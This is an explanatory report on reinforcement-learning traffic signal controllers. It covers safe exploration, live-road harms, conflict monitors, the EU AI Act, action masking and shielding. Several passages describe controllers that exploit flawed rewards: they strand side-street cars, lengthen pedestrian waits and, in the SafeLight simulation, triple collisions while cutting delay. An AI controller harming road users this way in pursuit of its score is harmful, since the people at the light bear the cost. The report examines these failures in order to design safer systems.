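# Safe exploration for reinforcement learning in urban traffic, and the use of simulators in place of live training

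## How does a traffic signal learn by trial and error?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by letting it act, scoring the results and making better-scoring actions more likely. In a traffic signal, the controller is the program that decides which vehicles have green and for how long, and the score usually reflects how long people wait. Researchers have tried RL on signals since the 1990s because a signal that learns from its own intersection does not need an engineer to model the traffic there in advance. However, if the signal learns at a live intersection, its errors affect people who are travelling. Safe exploration means learning by trial while keeping the harm done during learning within set limits. For traffic signals, researchers have so far usually done this by running the trials in a simulator.

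### Phases, cycles and clearance

At a four-leg intersection, a north-south road crosses an east-west road, and traffic keeps to the right. Northbound and southbound vehicles can go straight at the same time, but northbound and eastbound vehicles can't because their paths cross. A phase is a set of movements that have green together, so the simplest signal has two phases, one for each road. Busier intersections add phases for left turns, which cut across oncoming traffic. A cycle is one complete run through the phases.

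Every green light has a minimum length. A since-replaced edition of the US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* gives typical minimums of 10 to 15 seconds for through traffic on a major road with a speed limit above 40 mph, and 2 to 5 seconds for a left turn. A green that ends sooner than drivers expect raises the risk of rear-end crashes. The minimum can be much longer where pedestrians cross alongside the traffic and have no button to press. The green must then cover a walk signal of about 7 seconds plus the time to cross, which is about 17 seconds for a 60-foot road at 3.5 feet per second. Engineers also set a maximum green, which limits the wait on the other approaches and stops a broken detector from holding one road green indefinitely.

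A clearance interval separates two conflicting phases. It consists of a yellow, usually followed by a short red on all sides. The yellow gives a driver time to react and stop, or to reach the intersection if it is too late to stop. The red gives the last vehicle time to get across. In a worked example from FHWA, the interval is 5.6 seconds (3.6 of yellow and 2.0 of red) for traffic approaching at 30 mph down a 4% slope towards an intersection 70 feet wide.

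Traffic engineers count roughly the length of the clearance interval as lost time at each change of phase. According to the glossary of the National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015), the time gained from vehicles that enter on yellow roughly cancels the time lost while the next queue starts moving. A two-phase signal with the clearance interval above loses 11.2 seconds per cycle, which is 19% of a 60-second cycle or 9% of a 120-second one. Because of this lost time, a signal that switches to serve three waiting cars may leave everyone worse off a minute later.

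### Fixed-time, actuated and adaptive control

The oldest way to run a signal is fixed-time control, in which an engineer works out the green times in advance from average traffic and the signal repeats them. Most towns have separate plans for the morning peak, the evening peak and the hours between. Fixed-time control needs no detectors and makes it easy to line up the greens along a street. But it can't respond to an accident or an unexpected football crowd, and the plans become less suitable as traffic changes. Hunt, Robertson and colleagues (1981) noted in *SCOOT* that many towns were running plans based on traffic counts that were months or years out of date.

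Actuated control uses detectors, commonly wire loops in the road surface. The signal holds a green while vehicles keep arriving and ends it when a long enough gap appears or the green reaches its maximum length. It can skip a phase if nobody is waiting for it. The rules never change, and each signal responds mainly to traffic on its own approaches.

Adaptive control replaces these rules by continuously calculating the best timing. The best-documented early case is SCOOT (Split, Cycle and Offset Optimisation Technique), which Britain's Transport and Road Research Laboratory began developing in 1973. Its detectors sit at the upstream end of each street. A central computer predicts the queue at each red light from the vehicles that pass over the detectors and a preset travel time to the stop line. A few seconds before every scheduled change of phase, the program compares making the change earlier,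 on time or later, and picks the option that best relieves the most heavily loaded approach. Each decision moves a change by at most a few seconds. Other routines adjust the cycle length and the timing of each signal relative to its neighbours. In surveys covering 62 signals in Glasgow and Coventry, Hunt and colleagues found about 12% less delay than under up-to-date fixed-time plans. Over 350 towns and cities now use TRL Software's *SCOOT*, by the developer's count.

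TRL Software's *MOVA* (Microprocessor Optimised Vehicle Actuation) is a common British choice for isolated intersections. It minimises delay in ordinary traffic and, once an approach becomes overloaded, switches to maximising the number of vehicles that get through. The Highways Agency's *All Purpose Trunk Roads MOVA System of Traffic Control at Signals* (2006) made it the standard mode for new signals on British trunk roads. The same document pointed engineers to SCOOT or fixed-time plans for large coordinated networks.

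SCOOT already uses a sort of trial and error, but the trials happen inside its traffic model. The program tests small changes there and applies only those that the model predicts will help, so no driver waits at a red light because of an experiment. The drawback is that SCOOT depends on the model, which goes wrong when, for example, vehicles park or turn off between the detector and the stop line. Hunt and colleagues built in corrections for such errors. Abdulhai, Pringle and Karakoulas (2003), in *Reinforcement Learning for True Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, raised the more general objection that one model of how traffic spreads out along a road can't fit every street, because each has its own driveways and side roads. They proposed that the signal learn the effects of its actions directly.

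### Signal control as a Markov decision process

Researchers model the signal's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the controller receives a description of the situation, takes an action, and gets a number that scores the result. The situation then changes, partly because of the action and partly by chance.

The state is a description of conditions at the intersection, which might include the queue on each approach, how long the vehicles there have waited, and which phase has green. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022) cites a systematic review of 26 years of research in which queue length was the most common component of the state (38%), followed by the current phase (11%).

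The action is the signalling decision. In 62% of the work in that review, the controller picks the next phase and its duration. In most of the rest, the signal keeps a repeating cycle, and the controller adjusts the cycle's length or how green time is divided within it.

The score is called the reward. A natural choice is negative delay. If nine vehicles wait for 10 seconds, the reward is −90 vehicle-seconds. Queue length is used more often than delay (in 30% of the work, against 13%), presumably because it is easier to measure.

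The controller learns a policy, which is a rule that picks an action based on the state. The best policy collects the most reward over the whole period, which may mean accepting a lower reward now for a higher one later.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action contain everything that matters for predicting what comes next. This is only roughly true of real intersections, because detectors miss vehicles and the state may not include a group of cars that a neighbouring signal is about to release. More elaborate frameworks handle partial information and several signals acting at once. Chen and colleagues note that each is more realistic but needs more computation, and that the plain version remains the most common.

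### The Q-learning update

Q-learning is a simple RL algorithm, and it is the one that Abdulhai and colleagues used. It keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for every combination of a state $s$ and an action $a$. The number estimates the total future reward from taking that action in that state and the best-rated actions afterwards. After each action, the algorithm corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

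Here:

- $r$ is the reward that followed the action.
- $s'$ is the state the intersection is in afterwards, and $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the value of the best-rated action $a'$ available there.
- $\gamma$ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
- $\alpha$ (alpha), the learning rate, also lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

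The term in brackets is the difference between the value estimated from the latest experience and the value the controller had stored. Suppose the signal makes a decision every 10 seconds and the reward is negative delay. East-west traffic has a green light, vehicles are queued on the north-south road, and the stored value of switching in this state is −200. The controller switches. Over the next 10 seconds an average of nine vehicles wait, so $r$ = −90. The best-rated action in the next state has a stored value of −100. With $\gamma$ = 0.9 and $\alpha$ = 0.1, the new estimate for switching is −90 + 0.9 × (−100) = −180. This is 20 higher than the stored value, so the update raises the stored value by a tenth of that difference, to −198.

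Switching the signal lowers the immediate reward because of the clearance interval, while the benefit of an emptied queue appears only in the value of later states. The $\gamma$ term lets the algorithm weigh that later benefit against the immediate loss. Repeated updates carry the benefit back, one step at a time, to the decision that produced it. With $\gamma$ = 0.9 and 10-second steps, delay one minute ahead counts at 53% of its full weight.

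Storing a separate number for every state soon becomes impractical. An intersection with four approaches, queues of 0 to 30 vehicles on each, and 60 possible values for the time since the last change has about 55 million states. Most of them will never occur, and the controller will meet many others only once or twice. The controller therefore has to generalise, so that experience with 23 waiting vehicles also informs its estimate for 24.

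### Why the controller has to explore

A controller that always took the best-rated action might never correct an early error in its estimates. Suppose it switches to north-south green with six vehicles waiting, and the truck at the front happens to pull away slowly. The stored value of switching falls below that of holding. The controller then holds whenever it meets that state, so it never tries switching there again and can't correct the estimate.

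The controller must explore, which means trying actions it does not currently rate best to learn their effects. Q-learning's estimates are guaranteed to settle on the right values in random traffic only if the controller tries every action in every state infinitely often while the learning rate gradually falls. Practitioners settle for trying each action often in the states that matter.

The standard method is called epsilon-greedy. The controller chooses an action at random with a small probability, epsilon, and otherwise takes the best-rated action. A signal that decides every 10 seconds makes 360 decisions an hour. If epsilon is 10%, about 36 of them are random. With four phases to choose from, about a quarter of those random choices will match the best-rated phase anyway, so around 27 decisions an hour differ from it.

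A given epsilon is much more disruptive when the controller makes decisions more often. Abdulhai and colleagues also settled on 10% random actions (their epsilon of 0.9 is the chance of the best action, the reverse of today's usage), but their controller chose every second whether to hold or change the signal. If a random action is equally likely to be either, the signal has a 5% chance of changing at random each second, and about 64% of greens would end this way within 20 seconds. They had to modify the random choices because exploratory changes kept landing in the first few seconds of a phase. They also tried starting with fully random behaviour and raising the share of best-rated actions to 90% once the controller had visited a state at least 35 to 50 times. That worked well too, but it concentrates the worst behaviour at the start.

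### From lookup tables to deep RL

Abdulhai and colleagues cite two earlier attempts to apply RL to signals. In a 1997 project, Thorpe trained signals to clear a fixed volume of traffic from a road network as fast as possible, and a 1998 thesis by Bingham had limited success. Their own test was a simulated crossing of two two-lane roads with no turning traffic. Each training episode (one run of fixed length) covered a two-hour peak, and the controller needed 200 to 400 episodes to reach stable performance. With two peaks per working day, a real intersection would take 100 to 200 working days to supply that much experience. The trained controller roughly matched a fixed-time plan when traffic was steady. When traffic varied, it cut delay to between 38% and 44% of the fixed-time figure. This comparison favors the RL controller, since actuated control would also have responded to the variation,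 although the researchers argued that actuated signals run much like fixed-time ones in heavy congestion. The controller stored its estimates in what was essentially a refined lookup table. In the 2010s, researchers replaced such tables with neural networks, an approach called deep RL. These networks can use much richer inputs, such as the position and speed of every vehicle, and estimate values for states that did not occur in training. Chen and colleagues describe explosive growth in the field since then, and note that deep RL in particular needs abundant data, which is costly to collect in the real world.

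### What safe exploration means

Researchers named exploration as a safety problem because random choices take no account of danger. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists safe exploration among five practical research problems concerning accidents in machine learning. Its running example is a cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Epsilon-greedy exploration does not distinguish between these experiments. The paper adds that more sophisticated methods, which follow one consistent experimental plan for a long stretch, could do more harm than scattered random actions. A traffic signal using such a method might test 90-second greens for a whole rush hour, instead of giving one unusual green every few minutes.

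The 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues put safe exploration on the AI safety agenda, but the idea is older. They called it arguably the most studied of their five problems, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, credits it to a 2014 paper by Pecka and Svoboda.

Definitions of safe exploration differ on whether later gains can justify harm during training. Amodei and colleagues said that exploratory actions should not have bad or irreversible consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines safe RL as collecting as much reward as possible while satisfying safety constraints, both during and after training. The first definition could allow a month of longer queues in exchange for years of shorter ones, while the second would enforce a limit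 on queues during that month too, whatever the later gain. The second is easier to check and probably easier to defend to the people waiting, so in this report "safe exploration" means learning within set limits.

### Harm from learning and harm from the finished policy

Safe exploration concerns harm done while the controller learns. A policy can also do harm after training, without taking any random actions, because its reward was badly chosen. Abdulhai and colleagues ran into a mild case. Their reward at first counted total delay, so the controller treated four equal queues the same as a mix of very long and very short ones with the same average. Twenty vehicles on one road and none on the other received the same penalty as ten on each. Better exploration would not have helped, since the controller had learned to optimize the reward it was given. The researchers fixed this by raising queue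 length to a power in the reward. With squares, for instance, the penalty is 400 for the uneven case and 200 for the even one. A finished policy can also fail because the traffic it meets differs from the traffic it trained on, which Amodei and colleagues treat as a separate problem called distributional shift.

The harms that can reach the street depend on whether the signal is still learning after it is installed. Engineers can freeze a policy before installation. A frozen signal still reads the queues and picks an action from them, but its policy never changes and it makes no random choices, so it doesn't expose road users to exploration. It may still have been trained on a bad reward or fit local traffic poorly, in which case it will repeat the same mistake every day until someone retrains it.

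A signal that keeps learning can correct such mistakes and adapt when a new shopping centre changes the traffic. Abdulhai and colleagues saw this as the point of their work, and "true adaptive" in their title refers to it. They classed a controller that responds to live measurements with unchanging logic as merely real-time, which would cover a frozen policy as well. They expected to train their signals on a simulator first and let them continue learning after installation. Amodei and colleagues likewise thought that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, since a simulator can't capture every complex situation. Abdulhai and colleagues asked that exploration on the street proceed in small steps and never produce decisions that look obviously inappropriate to drivers. This standard is loose, because few drivers would notice a green that ended five seconds early, even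 if the vehicles it stranded went on to block the intersection behind them.

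## What can go wrong if it learns on a live intersection?

A signal that explores on the street will make some bad choices. Highway agencies already install equipment that blocks the most dangerous ones, such as giving two crossing roads a green light at the same time. This equipment does little to prevent choices that are legal but harmful, such as giving a busy road too little green time for an hour.

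### The conflict monitor

An experimental program can run on a separate computer and send its choices to the standard controller in the roadside cabinet, which switches the lamps. *Deploying a Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control Algorithm* (Wang, Severino and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that ran this way at four intersections in Chattanooga, Tennessee. It used a traffic model, not RL, to recalculate the green times every few minutes. Before passing on each new timing, the software checked that the controllers could accept it.

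The standard controller has its own rules about which phases can run together. In the type that dominates in the US, according to FHWA's *Traffic Control Systems Handbook*, barriers separate conflicting groups of phases, and the controller must finish one group before starting the next. Phases from different groups are therefore never green at the same time. The controller also inserts yellow and all-red intervals, whose lengths the engineer has set in advance. If a random action calls for east-west green while north-south traffic is moving, the controller first ends the north-south green in the normal way.

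A separate device in the cabinet, called a conflict monitor or malfunction management unit, checks the result. It can check for conflicting greens, short or missing clearance intervals, voltages outside the permitted range, and the loss of a regular "OK" signal from the controller. According to FHWA, when the device detects a fault, it overrides the controller and sets the intersection to flashing red on all sides, which American drivers must treat as an all-way stop. In Texas, TxDOT's *Traffic Signals Manual* likewise calls for only all-red flash after a malfunction. Washington State's transportation department (WSDOT, 2024) gets a monitor with every cabinet and tests it by simulating conflicting outputs and supply voltage failures.

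Random actions sent through a standard controller therefore don't normally produce conflicting greens. If a learning program replaced the controller and drove the lamps directly, the monitor would be the only safeguard. Each time it intervened, it would leave the intersection flashing red, often until a technician reset it.

The monitor checks lamps and voltages but receives no information about traffic. A signal can pass all the monitor's tests even if it gives one road 90% of the green time while the other backs up for a kilometre.

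### One hour of too little green

Suppose a lane receives 700 vehicles an hour and can discharge 1,800 an hour while its light is green. If the light is green 50% of the time, the lane can serve 900 vehicles an hour, which is enough. A learning controller then tries a policy that gives the lane green only 30% of the time. Capacity falls to 540 an hour, so after an hour 160 vehicles are left in the queue. At 7.5 metres per vehicle, the queue is 1.2 km long.

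Restoring the 50% share doesn't end the delay at once. The lane can now serve 200 more vehicles an hour than arrive, so the queue takes another 48 minutes to clear. It grows steadily to 160 vehicles and then shrinks steadily to zero, over 1.8 hours in all, which makes the total delay

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 160 \times 1.8 = 144 \text{ vehicle-hours.}$$

This comes on top of the ordinary waits at red lights. A driver who joins the queue when it is longest waits almost 11 minutes. The cross street gets more green during the bad hour, but it gains little if its queues were already clearing.

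The damage depends heavily on how far the controller cuts the green. The lane needs about 39% to keep up with 700 vehicles an hour, so in this simple calculation a cut from 50% to 40% leaves no lasting queue at all. (Real arrivals are uneven, and a lane that close to its limit would have some bad cycles.)

Duration matters even more. If the cut to 30% lasts $T$ hours, the delay is $144T^2$ vehicle-hours, because a longer error produces a longer queue, which also takes longer to clear. A six-minute error causes 1.44 vehicle-hours of delay. Ten such errors, with time to recover after each, cause about 14 vehicle-hours, a tenth of the delay from a single hour-long error. This supports the warning by Amodei and colleagues about methods that stick to one experimental plan for a long time. The share of random actions is therefore a poor measure of harm, because a controller that has stopped choosing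 at random but has settled on a bad policy can cause more delay than one that picks a wrong phase 27 times an hour.

The calculation assumes 1.2 km of road for the queue. If the next intersection upstream is 200 metres away, there is room for about 27 vehicles, and the queue reaches it in about 10 minutes, or sooner because some vehicles are always waiting at an ordinary red. The queue then blocks the upstream intersection, which engineers call spillback. Drivers there can't cross even on green, including those who weren't going to pass through the learning signal. A controller that scores only its own queues receives no penalty for this. Chen and colleagues point to a similar problem in the other direction, where clearing one intersection congests another a moment later.

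Spillback was the main worry in Chattanooga, where the four intersections are next to a highway and a shopping mall. City engineers wanted to keep queues from backing up onto the highway, so the team kept a camera view of an off-ramp on screen during the experiment. But Wang and colleagues report that under the existing timings, westbound left-turning traffic on the bridge already had too little green and its queue spilled back, while the through traffic beside it had more green than it needed. Harm from learning should therefore be measured relative to the harm the old timings already caused.

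### Long waits that barely affect the score

A controller can also make a few people wait a very long time because they count for little in its reward. With the 10-second steps and discount factor of 0.9 from the Q-learning example, a car that waits forever on a side street adds 10 vehicle-seconds of delay per step, for a discounted total of 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 vehicle-seconds. Serving that car takes two clearance intervals of 5.6 seconds and a green of at least 5 seconds, so traffic on the main road has to stop for about 16 seconds. If the main road carries 3,000 vehicles an hour, about 13 of them stop for an average of 8 seconds, which adds more than 100 vehicle-seconds of delay even before the queue starts to clear. The controller therefore scores best by keeping the car waiting until another one pulls up behind it.

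This is a fault in the score, so even a perfectly trained controller would have it. During learning the waits could be longer, because an early error might make the controller underrate the side-street phase in every state. A standard controller's maximum green setting would cap the wait, provided the learning program cannot override it.

The reward may leave out pedestrians. Chen and colleagues note that most simulations for RL signals assume cars of one size and one free-flow speed, although real signals also serve pedestrians, buses and emergency vehicles. A controller rewarded only for cutting vehicle delay gets no reward for ending a pedestrian's wait. It may even lose reward, because a 60-foot crossing needs about 24 seconds of green for the walk signal and the time to cross, while the cars on that approach might need only 5. People who have waited through several signal changes may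 give up and cross on red, risking injury. Vehicle detectors record neither the wait nor the crossing, so a team would have to count pedestrians separately to find out whether its experiment was causing this.

Ambulances raise a similar problem because a minute of an ambulance's delay lowers the reward by the same amount as a minute of any other vehicle's. Many signals have a preemption system, which gives an approaching emergency vehicle a green light whatever the program has chosen, but an ambulance at the back of a 1.2 km queue would still have to get past the vehicles ahead of it. The effect on ambulances would be hard to measure in a trial because few pass through any one intersection in an hour, and the average delay per vehicle could fall while emergency trips took longer.

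### Crashes under legal signals

Drivers also crash when every light is working correctly. Many intersections allow a "permitted" left turn, in which the driver has a green light at the same time as oncoming traffic and must wait for a gap. A conflict monitor treats this combination as legitimate and doesn't intervene.

*SafeLight* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) tested how RL affects crashes of this kind in SUMO, an open-source simulator that moves each vehicle individually. Simulated vehicles normally obey the rules and rarely collide, so the researchers raised the probability that a driver would ignore conflicting vehicles already in the intersection. In one comparison, on an invented four-way intersection, the fixed-time signal averaged 7.0 collisions per run over ten runs, while an RL controller trained without regard to safety averaged 24.5. The RL controller also cut average delay by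 61%, so it would have looked like a clear success if delay were the only measure. It had more collisions than fixed-time control in three other settings, two of which used real traffic flows from an intersection in Cologne.

The controllers in this comparison had finished training, so the collisions came from what they had learned, not from random exploration. Du and colleagues found that collisions generally increased when the controller could choose any phase next instead of following a fixed cycle. When they replayed crashes that still happened under one of their safety rules, they found two patterns, both involving the yellow light. In one, a driver turning left on green collided with an oncoming vehicle that had entered on yellow. In the other, a vehicle that had entered on yellow was still in the intersection when its light turned red and conflicting traffic started moving. A longer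 all-red interval would help with the second pattern, but the researchers left yellow and red timing for later work.

The researchers made the simulated drivers reckless on purpose, so these numbers don't estimate crash rates on a real street. The ratio between the two controllers is more informative, but it also depends on how the simulated drivers misbehave. The collisions were between vehicles, so they don't measure the risk to pedestrians. The experiment does show that a controller can reduce delay while increasing conflicts when its reward doesn't account for conflicts.

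Evidence from real roads points to the same parts of the signal. Du and colleagues cite analyses of crashes at signalised intersections, including one from Hong Kong, that identified red-light violations, changes in yellow time and left-turn phases as critical factors. These studies cover conventional signals, so they suggest where an exploring signal might cause crashes but not how often. Du and colleagues also claim that poor signal timing at intersections causes roughly a quarter of US road accidents, but they give no source. They have better support for the statement, credited to the Federal Highway Administration, that more than half of fatal and injury crashes happen at or near intersections, though most of those crashes may have little to do with timing.

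Exploration could add to rear-end and red-light crashes just by changing the signal more often. Each time a light turns yellow, the drivers closest to it must decide whether to brake or continue, and a driver who brakes may have someone behind who expected to go through. A two-phase signal with a 120-second cycle turns yellow 60 times an hour. With a learning controller that changes phase every 30 seconds, this happens 120 times an hour, and less predictably. Field data would be needed to show whether crashes would also double, since drivers might become more careful at a signal they can't predict, or might start running it.

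Serious crashes are also too rare for the controller to learn from. An intersection may go a year or more without one, while the controller receives a delay score every few seconds. If routinely ending greens early raised injury crashes from one a year to two, a few months of training would probably still include none. Engineers therefore have to build knowledge about crashes into the system in advance, for example as rules that forbid certain actions.

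### Twenty weeks of peak hours

Training on the street would take months. If a controller needs 100 one-hour episodes of peak traffic and the team uses one peak hour each weekday, training takes 20 weeks. It could take longer, since the simulated signal in Abdulhai and colleagues' study needed at least 200 episodes of two hours each. If 27 decisions an hour differ from the best-rated one, the controller would make 2,700 such decisions over the 20 weeks, and about 70,000 vehicles would pass through the single lane in the queue example.

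A controller that learned around the clock would collect 100 hours in just over four days, but traffic would be light for most of them, which would teach it little about the peak. Pooling data from ten similar intersections could cut the time to two weeks, but the number of people exposed would stay about the same, and the pooled policy might not suit any of the ten very well.

A simulator avoids the wait because it can run many times faster than real time, with several copies running at once. It also has two other advantages that a real street lacks.

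One problem is that a live intersection can't be reset between trials. A simulator can start every episode from the same empty road, but on the street, a bad hour leaves 160 vehicles queued, and the next trial starts with them. For the following 48 minutes, even an excellent policy would record long delays caused by the previous one. The team could wait for the queue to clear before starting the next trial, but by then the peak may be over.

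The other is repetition. A simulator can test two policies on exactly the same vehicles arriving at the same seconds, which is impossible on the street because each day's traffic happens only once. If average delay varies by 10% from day to day (one standard deviation), a team needs about 63 weekdays under each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of 5%, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Comparing two policies would therefore take about 25 weeks, and traffic may change over that time.

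Changing traffic limited the evaluation in Chattanooga. The experiment ran from 11:30 a.m. to 1:30 p.m. on four days in June 2021. Wang and colleagues note that an evaluation would usually cover a longer period, but traffic was still shifting after the pandemic shutdowns, so they compared the experiment only with the weeks immediately before and after it.

Poor measurements are another difficulty. A simulator can report the position of every vehicle, but the Chattanooga team had to discard some camera detectors because their readings made no sense as traffic data. Where the team had no good detector for a stretch of road, it assumed a constant level of congestion based on past observations. That may be acceptable for a program that calculates timings from a model, but an RL controller scored on a constant would get the same reward on that road whatever it did, so it would learn nothing about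 traffic there.

### The people who bear the trials

Medical researchers normally ask patients before enrolling them in a trial. Nobody can ask the 700 drivers who enter a lane in an hour, and most of them would have no way of knowing that an algorithm was experimenting with the light ahead. A driver who did know might be able to take another route, but a passenger in an ambulance would not have that choice.

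An exploring controller deliberately takes actions that it estimates to be inferior, which leaves the people at the light worse off so that later travellers can benefit. Cities also retime their signals constantly without asking anyone, and a new timing plan is a sort of experiment, often a badly measured one. But an engineer who installs a new plan expects it to improve traffic as a whole.

Regular commuters may both suffer the delays during training and benefit from the finished policy, which makes those delays easier to defend. But the savings can take a long time to offset them. Suppose the finished policy saves each of the 700 vehicles five seconds, or just under one vehicle-hour per hour of operation. Offsetting one bad hour of training that added 144 vehicle-hours of delay would then take about 148 hours. At one peak hour per weekday, that is nearly 30 weeks. Ten such hours would take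 almost six years to offset, by which time the traffic would have changed and the policy might need retraining.

A city's transportation department can approve an experiment on behalf of road users, much as it approves roadworks. This approval is weaker than consent, because the people affected haven't agreed to anything and can't withdraw. It is easier to justify when the department can state in advance the worst a traveller might face, such as a maximum wait, and end the trial if the signal exceeds that limit. The Chattanooga team worked in roughly this way. City engineers helped monitor the experiment, the program could change only how green time was divided within the midday plan, and the controllers returned to their old timings after each session.

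### Traffic signals under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act permits the uses of AI it classes as high-risk, but imposes duties such as human oversight and technical documentation. These uses include AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. A signal controller may not count as a safety component, since its usual purpose is to reduce delay.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) contain arguments for and against classifying an RL signal controller as a safety component. Under the general test, a safety component directly protects infrastructure against risks that would lead to physical harm, and a system that only optimises performance doesn't qualify. Assessors should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. A manufacturer could therefore argue that its RL program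 only optimises traffic flow and that the conflict monitor provides the protection.

The examples in the same draft make that argument hard to sustain. They list as high-risk an AI system that monitors road traffic and adjusts the traffic lights accordingly. In a related example, a malfunction in a control system that exchanges data with road users could cause gridlock, obstruct ambulances and make accidents more likely at busy junctions. A conflict monitor prevents few of these problems. The draft does exempt a platform that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering any change on the road, so in practice the dividing line seems to be whether the system changes the lights. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) adds that a system counts as a safety component under the Act if its maker intends it to perform a safety function, or if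 its failure would endanger people or property. An RL signal controller fits the second criterion more easily than the first.

Even so, many towns may fall outside the rule. The European Commission interprets it as covering only road authorities and operators that a member state has formally designated as critical entities, so the same controller could be high-risk in one city but not in another. ERTICO (2023), writing for an industry group on traffic management, had asked for an assessment based on how critical each system is. The draft assesses only how critical the operator is as a whole, so it treats a signal on a quiet side street the same as one outside a hospital if the same designated authority runs both.

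None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start date for this category to 2 December 2027. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission had not adopted the final guidelines by 20 November 2026, so the traffic-light example could still change. Systems already in service on the start date generally come under the Act only if someone significantly changes their design afterwards. But those intended for public authorities, which would include most traffic signals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

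## Can dangerous signal changes be ruled out before learning starts?

Many can, because the most dangerous changes are easy to describe in advance: giving two crossing roads green together, skipping a yellow, or ending a walk signal while people are still in the road. A standard controller and its conflict monitor already block some of these. But when the monitor blocks a change, it leaves the intersection flashing red, and a learning program that keeps requesting forbidden changes wastes much of its experience. Researchers have built rules against these changes into the learning program, so it can't make a forbidden change even when it chooses at random.

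### Action masking at an intersection in Lemgo

Action masking removes forbidden actions from the controller's choices before it picks one. *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Sabatelli, 2022) applied it to a SUMO model of an intersection in Lemgo, Germany, using traffic measured during an afternoon rush hour.

Their controller chooses among eight phases. One is red for everybody, and the other seven are combinations of greens that traffic engineers consider acceptable, such as green for vehicles from the east and west together. No phase gives green to two crossing roads, so the controller can't choose that combination.

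Changes between safe phases also need clearance intervals, so the researchers drew the phases as a graph, with an arrow for every change that can ever be legal. A function attached to each arrow returns 1 if the change is legal now and 0 if it isn't, depending on which phases have run and for how long. The path from east-west green to north-south green goes through the all-red phase, which has to last more than 6 seconds. One phase with a pedestrian green must run for at least 10 seconds before the pedestrians get a red light. Staying in the same phase also counts as an arrow, and its function returns 0 once the phase reaches its maximum length.

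Each decision then takes four steps:

1. The program updates its record of the current phase and how long it has lasted.
2. It evaluates the arrows and produces the mask, a list of eight ones and zeros.
3. The neural network gives each phase a probability, and the mask sets the forbidden ones to zero.
4. The controller picks from the phases that remain, and separate signal software turns the choice into lamp colours.

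A second mask removes behaviour that is legal but irritating. Suppose the east-west queue has cleared and the controller goes to all-red before giving north-south traffic a green. During those 6 seconds, more vehicles arrive from the east and west. The controller may then score best by giving them green again, so the north-south drivers keep waiting and the all-red pause has served no purpose. Müller and Sabatelli forbade this pattern because they thought it would stress drivers, and they cite research linking driver stress to driving safety. A phase is available only if both masks allow it.

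### Renormalising the probabilities

Müller and Sabatelli trained their controller with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a network to output a probability for each action, whereas Q-learning stores a value for each action. The controller explores by choosing actions at random according to these probabilities, and training gradually raises the probability of actions that turn out better than expected.

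Once the mask has set some probabilities to zero, the rest no longer add up to 1, so the program has to rescale them. If $p_i$ is the original probability of action $i$ and $m_i$ is its entry in the mask (1 or 0), the new probability is

$$p_i' = \frac{m_i\, p_i}{\sum_j m_j\, p_j}$$

Suppose the network gives four phases probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the mask forbids the first. The other three sum to 0.50, so dividing by 0.50 gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The second phase is still twice as likely as the third. Programs usually get the same result by replacing the forbidden action's raw score with a huge negative number before they convert the scores to probabilities. (Müller and Sabatelli's equations treat the remaining probabilities as unchanged, which can't be right whenever the mask removes an action that had some probability.)

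Huang and Ontañón (2020) showed in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* that masking still produces valid updates for methods like PPO. Masking also works in Q-learning, where the program restricts both the random choices and the search for the best-rated next action to permitted actions. An epsilon-greedy signal still explores, but only among permitted changes.

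Müller and Sabatelli compared masking with their earlier design, in which a safety layer checked each request after the controller had made it. If the request was illegal, the signal stayed in its current phase, or moved on if that phase had reached its maximum length. They trained each version five times. The table gives averages for the best three controllers of each kind. A reward closer to zero is better. The wait times are the longest wait at each lane or crossing, averaged over the intersection.

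| | Safety layer | Safety mask | Safety mask plus driver-stress rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | −749 | −707 | −750 |
| Longest vehicle wait (s) | 62.2 | 53.3 | 58.4 |
| Longest pedestrian wait (s) | 14.1 | 18.7 | 14.8 |
| Travel time through the intersection (s) | 53.1 | 50.5 | 51.4 |

These averages understate the advantage of masking. Two of the five controllers with the safety layer got stuck on poor policies and scored below −1,200, while all ten masked controllers scored between −686 and −771. The researchers attribute this to masked controllers exploring more efficiently because they have fewer actions to try.

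The safety mask also made pedestrians wait longer, although every signal change was legal. A mask does not correct faults in the reward. This reward gave a second of pedestrian waiting a quarter of the weight of a second of vehicle waiting, and the masked controllers were better at exploiting that difference.

### Shielding

A rule that checks only the next signal change can allow one that leads to danger several steps later. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed computing in advance which actions always leave the controller a safe way to continue. The resulting shield checks each action during and after learning.

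The engineer writes the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. Software translates them into a safety automaton, a diagram of states that tracks what the system has done and marks which states break a rule. The engineer also supplies a rough model of how the surroundings can respond to each action. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings always respond in the worst way the model allows. It finds every state from which the controller can stay safe indefinitely, and the shield blocks an action only if it could lead out of that set.

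One of their examples is a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. Up to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield keeps the valve closed above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could take the tank from 94 litres to 100.

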